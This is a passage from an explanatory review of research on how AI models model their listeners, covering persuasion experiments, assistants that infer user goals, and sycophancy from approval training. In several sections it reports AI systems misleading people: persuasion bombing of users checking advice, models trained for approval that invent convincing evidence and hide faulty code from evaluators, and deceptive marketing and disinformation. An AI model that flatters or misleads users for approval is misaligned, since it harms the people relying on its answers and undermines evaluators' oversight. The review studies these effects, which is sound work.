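| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI model and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

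The AI models normally wrote 294 words per message and replied within a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues matched the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models lost their lead and tied with the coached debaters (95% interval for the difference, −1.7 to 1.6 points). The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and listeners' ratings of how much they had learned fell nearly twice as far as their ratings of how well the persuader understood them.

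Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After the researchers adjusted for this number, no clear difference remained between AI models and people. This is strong evidence that the models were more persuasive because of volume, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the claims themselves, because the restricted version also wrote less and replied more slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues had also instructed the models in these experiments to persuade by providing information. They did not test a model told to find out what the listener cared about, which might have done better or worse.

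The human persuaders provide some indirect evidence. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the listener's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts. But the persuaders chose their own methods, so those who asked questions may have been weaker in other ways or had listeners who were harder to persuade.

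Making more claims may also compensate for not knowing the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that it may raise the chance of including an argument the listener is receptive to. If each claim has a 5% chance of being such an argument, 12 claims will include at least one 46% of the time, and 37 claims 85% of the time. A persuader who knew the right argument would need only that one. The researchers couldn't distinguish this explanation from the possibilities that each claim adds a little persuasion or that people take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

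AI models may have another advantage that doesn't depend on what they know about the listener. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI model tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, because they thought it was less open to persuasion and saw less point in trying. Arguing back makes people harder to persuade, since they have to come up with reasons for their existing view. When Tomaino and a co-author told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or asked them to try to persuade it, they argued more and its advantage shrank. The advantage disappeared when participants read a message they couldn't answer.

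This is a case of premise 1, as is people's distrust of Cicero. But it probably explains little of the lead over expert persuaders, because listeners in that comparison weren't told which kind of persuader they had. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest a related effect, that long, rapid messages leave people less opportunity to think of replies.

### Is answering objections a form of listener modelling?

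A defender of listener modelling could reply that these chatbots were modelling their listeners all along. If someone says that a carbon tax would hurt poor families, the chatbot talks about poor families, which requires some grasp of what the person thinks. According to Simon, conversations in the 2025 study were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single static messages, depending on the model. Listener modelling might explain this difference, because conversation lets a persuader adapt.

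The reply is right that the chatbots use information about their listeners, but answering an objection someone has just typed doesn't require inferring a hidden belief or planning how to change it. A simple behavioural rule, such as answering any worry about cost with evidence of savings, may be enough. A conversation also lasts longer than a static message, holds people's attention better and leaves room for more facts. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

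Experiments that varied the persuader's knowledge of the listener suggest that a detailed model of the listener can make a persuader more effective, but that current persuaders get much of their effect without one. Han and colleagues' persuader improved when it had estimates of opinions that the listener might not have stated, so persuaders can gain from doing more than responding to what people say. MindGames shows that o3 could persuade people even though it asked them almost nothing and chose facts that would not have moved a strictly rational listener. These results don't rule out that the human experts and the restricted AI model, which moved listeners by similar amounts, adapted to them equally well.

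A chatbot can also answer objections without considering whether they are right. In a study reported by MIT Sloan, 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG used GPT-4 to help decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Many asked it to clarify or justify its suggestions. GPT-4 often responded with more attempts to convince them, which the researchers called "persuasion bombing". The employees were trying to check the advice, and sometimes a good reply would have been that the advice was wrong.

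### Effects outside the experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their listeners again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI models' remaining effect is still notable for one chat many months earlier.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that experimental results have not carried over to the real world. He reasons that if campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and he finds no evidence of them. This is a good reason to doubt dramatic predictions but weak evidence against modest effects. A shift of one or two points would be hard to detect among everything else that affects an election, and those who use such tools have little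 reason to publicise them.

Simon thinks the main obstacle is getting people's attention. Participants in the experiments were paid to spend a quarter of an hour with a persuader, whereas most people ignore political messages. He cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading a voter would cost $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaigning; the language model is cheaper, but not radically so.

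If attention is the obstacle, experiments may understate the value of knowing the listener. A paid participant will read 37 claims even if most are irrelevant, whereas someone free to close the window may leave after two. A persuader who knows what that person cares about could start with it. Relationships may matter for the same reason. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that all their persuaders were strangers to their listeners, and that friends or doctors, whom people know and trust, might be harder to beat.

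### Persuasive gain and benefit to the listener

None of these experiments was designed to help the listener, and in MindGames a persuader who succeeds always leaves the target with less than its best option would give. Moore and colleagues built every game so that a fully informed target would choose neither the persuader's proposal nor the one it started with. In the earlier example, moving from C to A raises the target's true total from 0 to 1. This counts as an improvement by the decision measure of usefulness, but the target would have got 2 by choosing B. When people played the target and earned a dollar for each best choice, their bonuses averaged 9 cents, while human persuaders averaged 55 cents.

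A persuader who wanted to help could state all nine facts without knowing anything about the target. In this game, a persuader needs to model the target's mind only to steer the target away from the best proposal.

The policy conversations had no agreed best choice, so what matters is whether people's beliefs became more accurate, and a change of opinion alone isn't evidence of that. Suppose a fast persuader makes 37 claims, 80% of them true, and a slow one makes 12, 90% of them true. The fast persuader's listener hears about 30 true claims and 7 false ones, while the slow persuader's listener hears about 11 true claims and 1 false one. Which listener ends up better informed depends on what the false claims are about and how many claims each listener remembers. Even true claims can mislead if the speaker leaves out everything on the other side.

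Listeners in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as closely associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot, and about as closely associated with a change of opinion. Asking people whether a conversation informed them is therefore no substitute for testing what they know afterwards.

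The loss of accuracy isn't inevitable. Some of the AI models in the 2026 experiments made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Since listeners don't penalise false claims, the difference must come from how developers train and instruct a model. A persuader that is accurate and offers many facts might leave people better informed than the campaign material they would otherwise have seen, much of which is selective or misleading. Hackenburg and colleagues mention both this possibility and the risk that people receive more information than they can absorb.

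In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, then decided how much of their own £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control group, those who had talked to Claude gave 21 pence more on average, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. The money may well benefit children, but whether the donors themselves made a better decision by their own standards depends on whether they would still endorse it after thinking it over. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

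## Whether assistants and teammates gain from modelling the user

The charity appeals may have benefited a third party more than the person being persuaded. An assistant or teammate, by contrast, succeeds only if the user does, so if modelling the user helps it do its job better, the user gains too. Because the agent's and the user's interests don't conflict, these cases are a simpler test of premise 3, that agents can learn a model of people and act on it.

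### Choosing what to show the user

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, built an assistant that tries to give users accurate beliefs and leaves the decisions to them. The assistant forms its own belief $b(s)$ about the state of the world, then picks the observation $o$ that should bring the user's belief closest to it:

$$o^{*} = \arg\min_{o}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(b(s)\,\|\,\hat b_H(s\mid o)\big).$$

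Here $\hat b_H(s\mid o)$ is the assistant's prediction of what the user will believe after seeing $o$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which human-regularised search also uses to measure distance. If the assistant is certain that the state is $s^{*}$, the divergence equals $-\log \hat b_H(s^{*}\mid o)$, so the assistant picks the $o$ that it predicts will make the user most confident in $s^{*}$. It then behaves like a speaker in the rational speech act model who has no message costs and always chooses the best message.

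The assistant needs to know how the user forms beliefs, but not what the user is trying to do. To learn how the user forms beliefs, it asks after each attempt what the user's goal was and works out how someone with that goal would act in every state. It then searches for the way of forming beliefs that best explains what the user did. This is inverse planning with a known goal, so the assistant only has to infer the beliefs.

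Twelve people tried the assistant in four tasks. In one, they had to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid without seeing where they were or which way they were facing. At each step they learned of one object in front of them and could look for it on a map. Some objects appeared in several places, and the researchers had deliberately left some of the unique ones off the map.

With 25 squares and four directions, a lost player could be in any of 100 states. Suppose a plant is visible from ten of them. Mentioning a plant raises the probability of the true state from 1/100 to 1/10. Mentioning an object visible from only one state raises it to 1 if the object is on the player's map, and otherwise leaves it at 1/100.

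An assistant that assumed players knew every object often mentioned objects missing from their maps. A second version learned from players' moves that they ignored these objects, and mentioned only unique objects that were on the map. Players approached the goal faster with the second version than with the first, and significantly faster than with no assistant ($p < 0.01$). Players always used the second version last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The gap in players' knowledge was easy to learn because it was the same for everyone and the assistant could describe it with a single number.

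Another task involved a bias that the researchers hadn't introduced. People landing a simulated spacecraft often let it tilt too far, perhaps because they underestimate small tilts. The assistant could change only the angle shown on a tilt indicator. If a player reads a 15-degree tilt as 10 degrees, for example, the indicator should show 15 when the true angle is 10. The assistant learned to exaggerate the angle by a different amount for each player, and players kept the craft more level ($p < 0.05$).

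The exaggerated display is a false message meant to produce a true belief. It works only while the misreading lasts, since a player who learned to correct for the misreading would overreact to the display. The study with people also didn't measure their beliefs about the tilt. Players said the tilt was easier to notice, but a livelier indicator may simply have made them react sooner.

In the other two tasks, the researchers assumed they already knew the user's limitation. One task resembled the pixel debates of Irving and colleagues, but with one cooperative assistant instead of two rivals. People tried to identify a handwritten digit as rows of pixels appeared one at a time. Their accuracy, averaged over the whole sequence, was 74.2% when the assistant chose the order of the rows and 71.7% when the order was random, a small but significant difference. The assistant helped much more in a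 driving game with a delayed video feed, where it predicted the current view and displayed that instead. Nearly every driver would benefit from an up-to-date picture, so the assistant needed to know almost nothing about the individual.

### Working out the goal while helping

Many assistants have to discover what the user wants after they have started helping. Researchers call this an assistance game, in which the human and the assistant share a reward but only the human knows what earns it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) creates one in a simplified version of the building game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans. Both players gain a point when a block is correctly placed or removed, and lose a point when a block is incorrectly placed or removed.

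If the assistant thinks a block is right with probability $p$, placing it earns an average of

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

points, so placing it pays off only if $p$ is above one half. An assistant can dig the foundations with little knowledge of the plan, but it needs to know much more before adding decorations. A standard reinforcement learning method did badly because most of the blocks it tried early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

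AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the self-play chess program, by estimating the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house and predicting the person's next action. A tree search uses both predictions to look ahead. With a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's block actions from 200 to 158, while the best version of the standard method built 7% and reduced them to 191. AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers switched off its search after training, so extra computation during the game doesn't explain its advantage. Laidlaw and colleagues think it learned better because it could practise predicting the goal separately from deciding what to do.

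The simulated person had to be realistic enough to prepare the assistant for real people. The researchers compared eight candidates, using recordings of five people building houses. Some had learned only to earn points, some imitated the recordings, and some used human-regularised search, which combines imitation with planning. The table shows four of them, with their prediction errors for people building alone (lower is better).

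| Simulated person | Error in predicting people's actions | House completed after five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 12.23 | 96% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% |
| Human-regularised search | 1.98 | 44% |
| Real people | – | 42% |

The imitation model predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell far behind real builders. Human-regularised search predicted actions almost as well and built about as fast as people do. It also seemed to produce the best assistants, judged by how well they worked with the other simulated people.

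In a study, 16 people each built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break the rest.

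The ratings don't show how much of this came from inferring the goal, because the imitation-trained assistant had learned to assist from only nine recorded sessions with an expert, whereas AssistanceZero had practised extensively with a simulated partner. The comparison with standard reinforcement learning is fairer because both methods were trained in the same game with the same simulated person, but it involved no real people.

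Assistance games also bear on premise 4, that agents will use their models for the listener's benefit. AssistanceZero's reward depended on whether the house matched the plan, so merely looking helpful would not have raised it. The researchers could use this reward because they knew the plan during training. For a chatbot, someone would have to supply the hidden goals. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest writing descriptions of many tasks, having one language model play a user with each task, and having another judge whether the assistant completed it.

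### Predicting the user's reply to a draft

A chatbot can also look for problems in its answer before the user has to point them out. Zeng and colleagues trained an assistant to do this in mathematics, coding and writing. The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small language model, and a larger one, Qwen3-32B, played the user. The simulated user had information that the assistant lacked, such as what a program was supposed to do. A conversation proceeds as follows:

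1. The assistant writes a short plan and chooses to ask, draft or commit. Asking sends the user a question. Committing submits the last draft the user saw and ends the conversation.
2. If it chooses to draft, it writes an answer and hides it from the user.
3. It predicts how the user would reply to that answer.
4. A fixed set of rules classifies the predicted reply as satisfied or unsatisfied, using signs such as question marks and the word "wrong".
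5. If the reply is unsatisfied, the assistant revises the draft and predicts again, up to three times. It then shows the latest draft to the user.

During training, the user's real reply to a draft shows what the assistant should have predicted. Users never see the discarded drafts, so after the conversation the researchers ask the simulated user how it would have replied to each of them. The assistant learns to assign a higher probability to all these replies. The full training objective is to minimise

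$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \eta\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}}.$$

The first term comes from a standard reinforcement learning method, which generates several conversations about the same task and makes the behaviour in the better-scoring ones more likely. The score is the quality of the final result minus a small penalty for the conversation's length. The second term measures how badly the assistant predicted the replies. The weight $\lambda$ is fixed, while $\eta$ shrinks when necessary so that learning to predict never has more than half as much influence on an update as learning to do the task.

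Accuracy in mathematics rose from 74.1% with the same reinforcement learning method alone to 79.6% with the new method, which adds both the cycle of drafting and revising and the training in prediction. A third version, with the cycle but no training in prediction, makes it possible to separate the effects of the two additions.

| Task and score | Reinforcement learning alone | With the drafting cycle | With the cycle and prediction training |
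|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, problems solved | 74.1% | 77.8% | 79.6% |
| Coding, tests passed | 48.9% | 47.0% | 51.1% |
| Writing, overlap with a reference text | 17.9 | 18.0 | 19.1 |

About two-thirds of the improvement in mathematics came with the drafting cycle, and the remaining 1.8 points are within the margin of error. In coding and writing, the cycle made little difference or lowered the score, and scores improved only with prediction training. When the researchers repeated the comparison without the penalty for long conversations, prediction training added 5.0 points in mathematics, 6.3 in coding and 1.1 in writing. Prediction training raised the score in all six comparisons, which is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

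In conversations where the user had to reply at least once, prediction training also reduced the number of replies by 8% in coding and 17% in writing, but made almost no difference in mathematics.

The assistant did learn to predict its user. In coding, the word overlap between predicted and actual replies rose from 14 to 44 on a 100-point scale. Without prediction training, the overlap ended at 13, even though the assistant had the same reward and talked to the same user. Premise 2 was that zero-sum training doesn't give an agent a model of people. This result extends it to cooperative training, where an agent can be rewarded for helping its partner and still not learn to predict what the partner will say.

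Zeng and colleagues call each of the assistant's predictions "a behavioral model of the user", and no part of their method represents what the user believes. If the assistant predicts that the user will say "you forgot the empty list", it can correct the program whether or not it has represented the user's aims. But a prediction can't replace information that only the user has. If the assistant doesn't know how the program should handle an empty list, it should ask the user rather than guess.

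Asking more questions did not necessarily help. After training, the assistant never asked questions in mathematics and rarely did in coding, but questions made up a third of its choices in writing. The researchers then added a bonus for varying its choices, which made it ask more often in every task. Scores fell in all six comparisons, by seven points in mathematics with the full method but only 0.3 in writing. The bonus also made the assistant commit more often in mathematics, so the extra questions may not explain the whole drop. It is still plausible that asking more doesn't help in mathematics, because the problems are fully stated and leave little to ask about.

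These gains may not carry over to real users. The assistant was trained and tested with the same simulated user, so it may have learned that model's habits, as Han and colleagues' persuader partly did with its training listener. The simulated user was also unusually well informed. In mathematics, it could tell whether an answer was right, which many people who need help cannot do. If a real user would accept a wrong answer, predicting their reply accurately would give the assistant no reason to correct the answer. Zeng and colleagues say the most important next step is a study with human users.

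### Training on stories

Other ways of improving theory of mind have done much less for assistants. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four techniques on the 2024 models GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. Two instructed the model to think about the user before answering, either by anticipating difficulties and follow-up questions or by considering what the user knew and wanted. The other two trained the model on stories like the Sally-Anne test, using either example answers or reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning could not be applied to GPT-4o.

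To make the stories more like conversation, the researchers replaced the main character's name with "I". Reinforcement learning improved Llama's performance on stories, raising its score from 61% to 81% on a version of the ToMi benchmark.

No technique led to a significant improvement when the models helped a simulated user with mathematics, physics, moral reasoning, coding or document editing. On the mathematics, physics and moral questions, GPT-4o's overall accuracy was 83.2% without the techniques and between 82.6% and 83.4% with them. Llama's accuracy fell slightly with all four techniques. The only significant change on those questions was in physics, where Llama's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 68.2% after training on example answers to stories.

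The techniques did better in emotional support and mental-health counselling. Asking GPT-4o to anticipate the user's needs raised its average rating from 7.37 to 7.58 on one set of conversations and from 7.36 to 7.54 on another, and both gains were significant. The effects on Llama were mixed. Reinforcement learning on stories improved Llama's ratings for listening but lowered those for ethics by 0.35 and 0.40 points.

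A hundred participants each had a three-round conversation about a topic that mattered to them, such as a job crisis or academic pressure. In each round, they ranked anonymous replies from the original model and its modified versions. The rankings showed no significant differences between versions of either GPT-4o ($p = 0.52$) or Llama ($p = 0.94$). Random rankings of the four GPT-4o versions would give each an average of 2.5, and the actual averages ran from 2.43 to 2.56. All the conversations were supportive, so the study doesn't show how people would rate the techniques in coding or mathematics.

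Gong and colleagues' results look inconsistent with those of Zeng and colleagues, especially since both studies took their coding and document-editing tasks from the same collections. One likely reason is that the models practised different things. Gong and colleagues' models learned to answer questions such as where someone would search for a letter opener, while Zeng and colleagues' assistant practised the tasks themselves, predicting replies to its own drafts and using the predictions to revise them. A person with a physics question rarely has a false belief of the Sally-Anne kind, and a model that could identify one would still have to work out what to do about it. This gap between knowing a belief and using it also appeared when models coordinated household jobs.

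Telling an assistant to think about the user doesn't teach it anything new about how users respond. Similarly, Han and colleagues found that in persuasion, an untrained model hardly benefited from estimates of its listener's opinions.

The other possible reasons have more to do with the experiments than with theory of mind. Zeng and colleagues' assistant may have benefited from familiarity with its simulated user, which the models trained on stories lacked. Gong and colleagues also used only 100 coding tasks and 100 documents, too few to reliably detect a four-point gain in coding. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train one copy of a model on stories and another on users' replies, then test them with users new to both.

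### Team scores and feeling understood

In real-time teamwork, an agent has less time to reason about its partner, but it can keep learning from the partner's actions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this in a burger-kitchen game based on *Overcooked*. The agent used GPT-4o mini and had a theory-of-mind module that the researchers could switch off. At regular intervals, the module summarised the person's habits in words, such as starting with the most urgent orders, and suggested how the agent should adapt.

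Eighty people took part, and the researchers kept the data from 68. Each played three games with the module on and three with it off, without knowing how the two agents differed. The researchers divided participants into four groups by who could send messages. People sent messages by clicking buttons such as "We need beef". The table gives the average of each person's best score.

| Who could send messages | Module off | Module on |
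|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 |

The module had no significant effect on the score in any group, but it made participants agree more strongly with the statement "I feel the agent understands me", by about a third of a standard deviation ($p < 0.001$). Most participants judged the agent's understanding by whether its actions complemented their own and avoided repeating work.

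The module may have been too weak to affect the score. Before the main experiment, the researchers tested it with a partner that followed fixed rules, and the team averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. The researchers describe this result as conclusive, but they ran only ten games in each condition, and scores varied so much that the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. If the benefit was real, people may have made the module unnecessary by adapting to the agent, as Carroll and colleagues suspected their players did. Both cooks could also see the whole kitchen, so the agent had few hidden beliefs to infer.

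Feeling better understood might encourage someone to trust an agent or keep working with it. It isn't evidence that the agent is more useful, because people felt better understood without scoring higher.

### When a message is worth its cost

Teams in which neither partner could send messages scored about 15 points more than teams in which both could. This suggests that messages got in the way, but the evidence is not firm, because each group had only 16 to 18 people and scores varied widely. Participants' accounts support this interpretation. Those who could send messages said it added to their workload, and most sent fewer than one per game. Most of those who could receive messages found them hard to follow while cooking and watched the agent's movements instead. Some found the messages useful because they could avoid a job that the agent said it was already doing.

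Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, propose a planner that weighs sending a message against doing something else. It is for agents that share household jobs while each sees only part of the house. A language model first reasons about what to do next. The planner extracts the assumptions in that reasoning, such as "the food is in the living room", and arranges them in a tree. Each assumption splits the tree into a branch where it is true and one where it is false, and each path ends in an action, which may be a message. The score of an action $a$ under a set of assumptions $S$ is

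$$U(S,a) = L(S)\,G(a) - \lambda\,C(a),$$

where $L(S)$ is the estimated likelihood that the assumptions are true, $G(a)$ is how much the action would then help, and $C(a)$ is its cost. The cost of moving depends on the distance, and the cost of a message depends on its length. The number $\lambda$ controls how much costs matter. The agent takes the action with the highest score.

Suppose an agent is looking for a cupcake, and finding it would be worth 0.9. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the cupcake is in the living room. Walking there carries a penalty of 0.2, so with $\lambda = 1$ the search scores $0.5 \times 0.9 - 0.2 = 0.25$. Asking a partner carries a penalty of only 0.05, but there is just a 30% chance that the partner knows where the cupcake is, so asking scores $0.3 \times 0.9 - 0.05 = 0.22$ and the agent goes to look. If the agent had seen the partner leave the kitchen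 a moment ago and put the chance that the partner knows at 60%, asking would score 0.49 and it would ask. Even a rough estimate of what the partner knows can therefore help the agent decide when to speak.

In two sets of simulated household jobs, the planner succeeded more often and worked more efficiently than methods that rely on frequent messages, with each of three language models. The likelihoods and gains in its formula are the model's rough estimates, not calculated probabilities, so the formula is only as good as those estimates. In a study with 12 people, participants found the planner's communication more efficient and trustworthy. These ratings show how people perceived its messages, which in the burger kitchen was separate from how well the team did.

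Cutting communication can make an assistant less accurate. When Zeng and colleagues removed the small penalty for long conversations, their assistant's accuracy rose from 79.6% to 82.2% in mathematics and from 51.1% to 54.4% in coding. It also showed the user 61% more text in mathematics and 15% more in coding. On writing tasks, every conversation ran to the six-turn limit, but the score hardly changed. The right amount of conversation therefore depends on the task and on how much the user's time is worth, so an assistant designed for one kind of work may talk too much or too little in another.

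### People who model the AI

The user also has to work out what the assistant knows. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) examined whether some people are better at this and get more out of AI as a result. They reanalysed an experiment in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone, then nine with help from either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. The data include 11,008 answers to 396 questions.

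People working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone and 39% for Llama alone. After adjusting for question difficulty and user ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. Llama helped substantially even though it was less accurate alone than the average participant.

To find out who gained most, they gave each person $i$ two abilities, $\theta_i$ for working alone and $\kappa_i$ for working with AI. The probability $P$ of a correct answer to question $j$ satisfies

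$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \begin{cases}\theta_i - \beta_j & \text{alone,}\\ \kappa_i - (\beta_j+\gamma_j) & \text{with AI,}\end{cases}$$

where $\beta_j$ is how hard the question is for someone working alone and $\gamma_j$ is how much AI changes that difficulty. If working with AI required no separate skill, a model with a single ability per person would fit just as well. The model with two abilities predicted unseen answers clearly better. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.34, so the people who did best alone were likely to do well with AI, but by no means certain to.

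Riedl and Weidmann then looked for a skill that might explain the difference. They had language models score each user's side of the conversation for signs of theory of mind, meaning that the user considered what the AI knew and could do and adapted the prompts accordingly. For example, a user might supply the measurements from a diagram that the AI can't see. Higher scores were linked to better performance with AI. This link was stronger than the one with solo performance, although the 95% interval for the difference only just excluded zero (0.02 to 1.26). The estimated link with solo performance was also positive, but its interval included zero (−0.16 to 0.99). The data are compatible with theory of mind mattering only when people work with AI, but also with a modest link to solo ability.

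The scores also predicted how good the AI's responses were, while solo ability did not. When the same person's prompts showed more theory of mind than usual, the AI's response also tended to be better than usual. A fixed characteristic such as experience with chatbots can't explain that variation.

It is harder to exclude the simpler explanation that the scores, which came from the prompts, may partly measure how clear and complete a prompt is. A complete prompt will get a better response whether or not its author thought about the AI's knowledge. Riedl and Weidmann adjusted for length, readability and spelling, and the association became stronger. But these features don't capture everything that makes a prompt good, and people weren't randomly assigned to think harder about the AI. Riedl and Weidmann accept that the study can't establish cause and effect. The scores also explain only a small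 part of the differences between people, since their correlation with the part of $\kappa$ that solo ability doesn't predict was 0.22.

A comparison with another experiment suggests that the back-and-forth itself matters. In that experiment, 1,621 people received an AI's recommendation with an explanation but couldn't reply. The advice helped when the AI was right, but on every question the AI got wrong, people who received advice did worse than people who didn't. In the conversations, people improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone. The two experiments used different questions and AI systems, so the ability to reply may not be the only reason for the difference. But people who can reply have more ways to catch an error, because they can ask for the AI's reasoning or supply a missing fact.

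Riedl and Weidmann suspect that people did most of the adapting in these conversations. Their evidence is indirect. They found no sign that particular people gained unusually much on particular kinds of question, which might happen if both sides were adjusting to each other. Neither AI model was trained to predict its users' replies, so the study doesn't show whether users would need this skill less with an assistant that was.

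## When an agent uses its model of the listener against the listener's interest

An assistant that can predict its user's replies can look for an answer that helps the user or for one the user will merely like. Premise 4 is that it will do the first, but whether it does depends largely on what its training rewards. Many chatbots learn partly from human feedback. People compare or rate answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Some developers also train chatbots on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

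### How approval can favour a wrong answer

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether his business plan is sound, and it isn't. The chatbot can explain the flaw, which users like him approve of 60% of the time, or praise the plan, which they approve of 80% of the time. Before any training on approval, it explains the flaw 90% of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, treat this training as a trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the original model. Human-regularised search makes the same trade-off, so the best policy has the same form,

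$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original policy, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$, the strength of the training, replaces $1/\lambda$. If the reward is the approval rate, the chatbot praises the bad plan 45% of the time when $\beta = 10$ and 86% of the time when $\beta = 20$. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy sycophancy.

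Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes flattery more common exactly when the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is higher for flattering answers than for honest ones, where $r$ is an answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of training. When training is weak, flattery increases if it earns more than honesty on average. When training is strong, a few flattering answers with very high rewards can be enough to increase it. If honest answers always earn 0.6, while nine in ten flattering answers earn 0.3 and the tenth earns 1, flattery that starts at 10% of answers falls to 8% when $\beta = 1$ but rises to 38% when $\beta = 10$.

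So far the chatbot has treated all users alike. Suppose instead that one user in five is easily flattered and approves of praise 90% of the time and criticism 50% of the time. The others approve of criticism 80% of the time and praise 30% of the time. A chatbot that can't tell users apart gets an average reward of 0.74 if it is always honest and 0.42 if it always gives praise, so training on approval makes it honest. A chatbot that recognises the easily flattered users can praise their plans and criticise everyone else's, which raises its average reward to 0.82. It uses its better model of its listeners to get more reward by misleading a fifth of them.

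The chatbot could also use its model of the user to raise the reward honestly. If it found a way to explain the flaw that won approval from easily flattered users 95% of the time, honesty would earn 0.83. But finding that explanation would require understanding the plan and what the user has overlooked, whereas flattery only requires knowing that the user likes praise. Training tends to favour the method that is easier to find, which here is flattery.

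### Wrong answers that people accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how training models for approval affects real evaluators. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one based on judgements of similar answers and the other on people's general preferences between chatbots. They rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests.

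Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
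| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the answers more correct, but the trained models invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test that an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, so they weren't being lazy.

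The models had no information about their individual judges. They learned what convinces people in general, much as debaters learned the weaknesses of a fixed judge. Training an agent on approval can therefore work against listeners' interests even when the agent has no model of any particular person.

Later work found similar effects in other settings. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Despite instructions to stay truthful, a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. These are relative increases, so they don't show how common deception was. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback systematically makes models more indifferent to the truth.

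*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that human approval only partly explains sycophancy. The paper measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one in three collections of human preferences. The difference was 10.6 points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where the user was right. Even a weak preference can matter, because strong training can amplify it.

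Models also show some deference before any training on approval. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text already shifted towards a wrong answer that somebody in the prompt endorsed, and shifted further if that person was a professor. But they largely kept their answers when a user objected, "I don't think that's right." Every version with further training gave up correct answers more often than its original model. That training included imitating example answers as well as training on preferences, so approval may not be the only cause.

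### Picking out susceptible users

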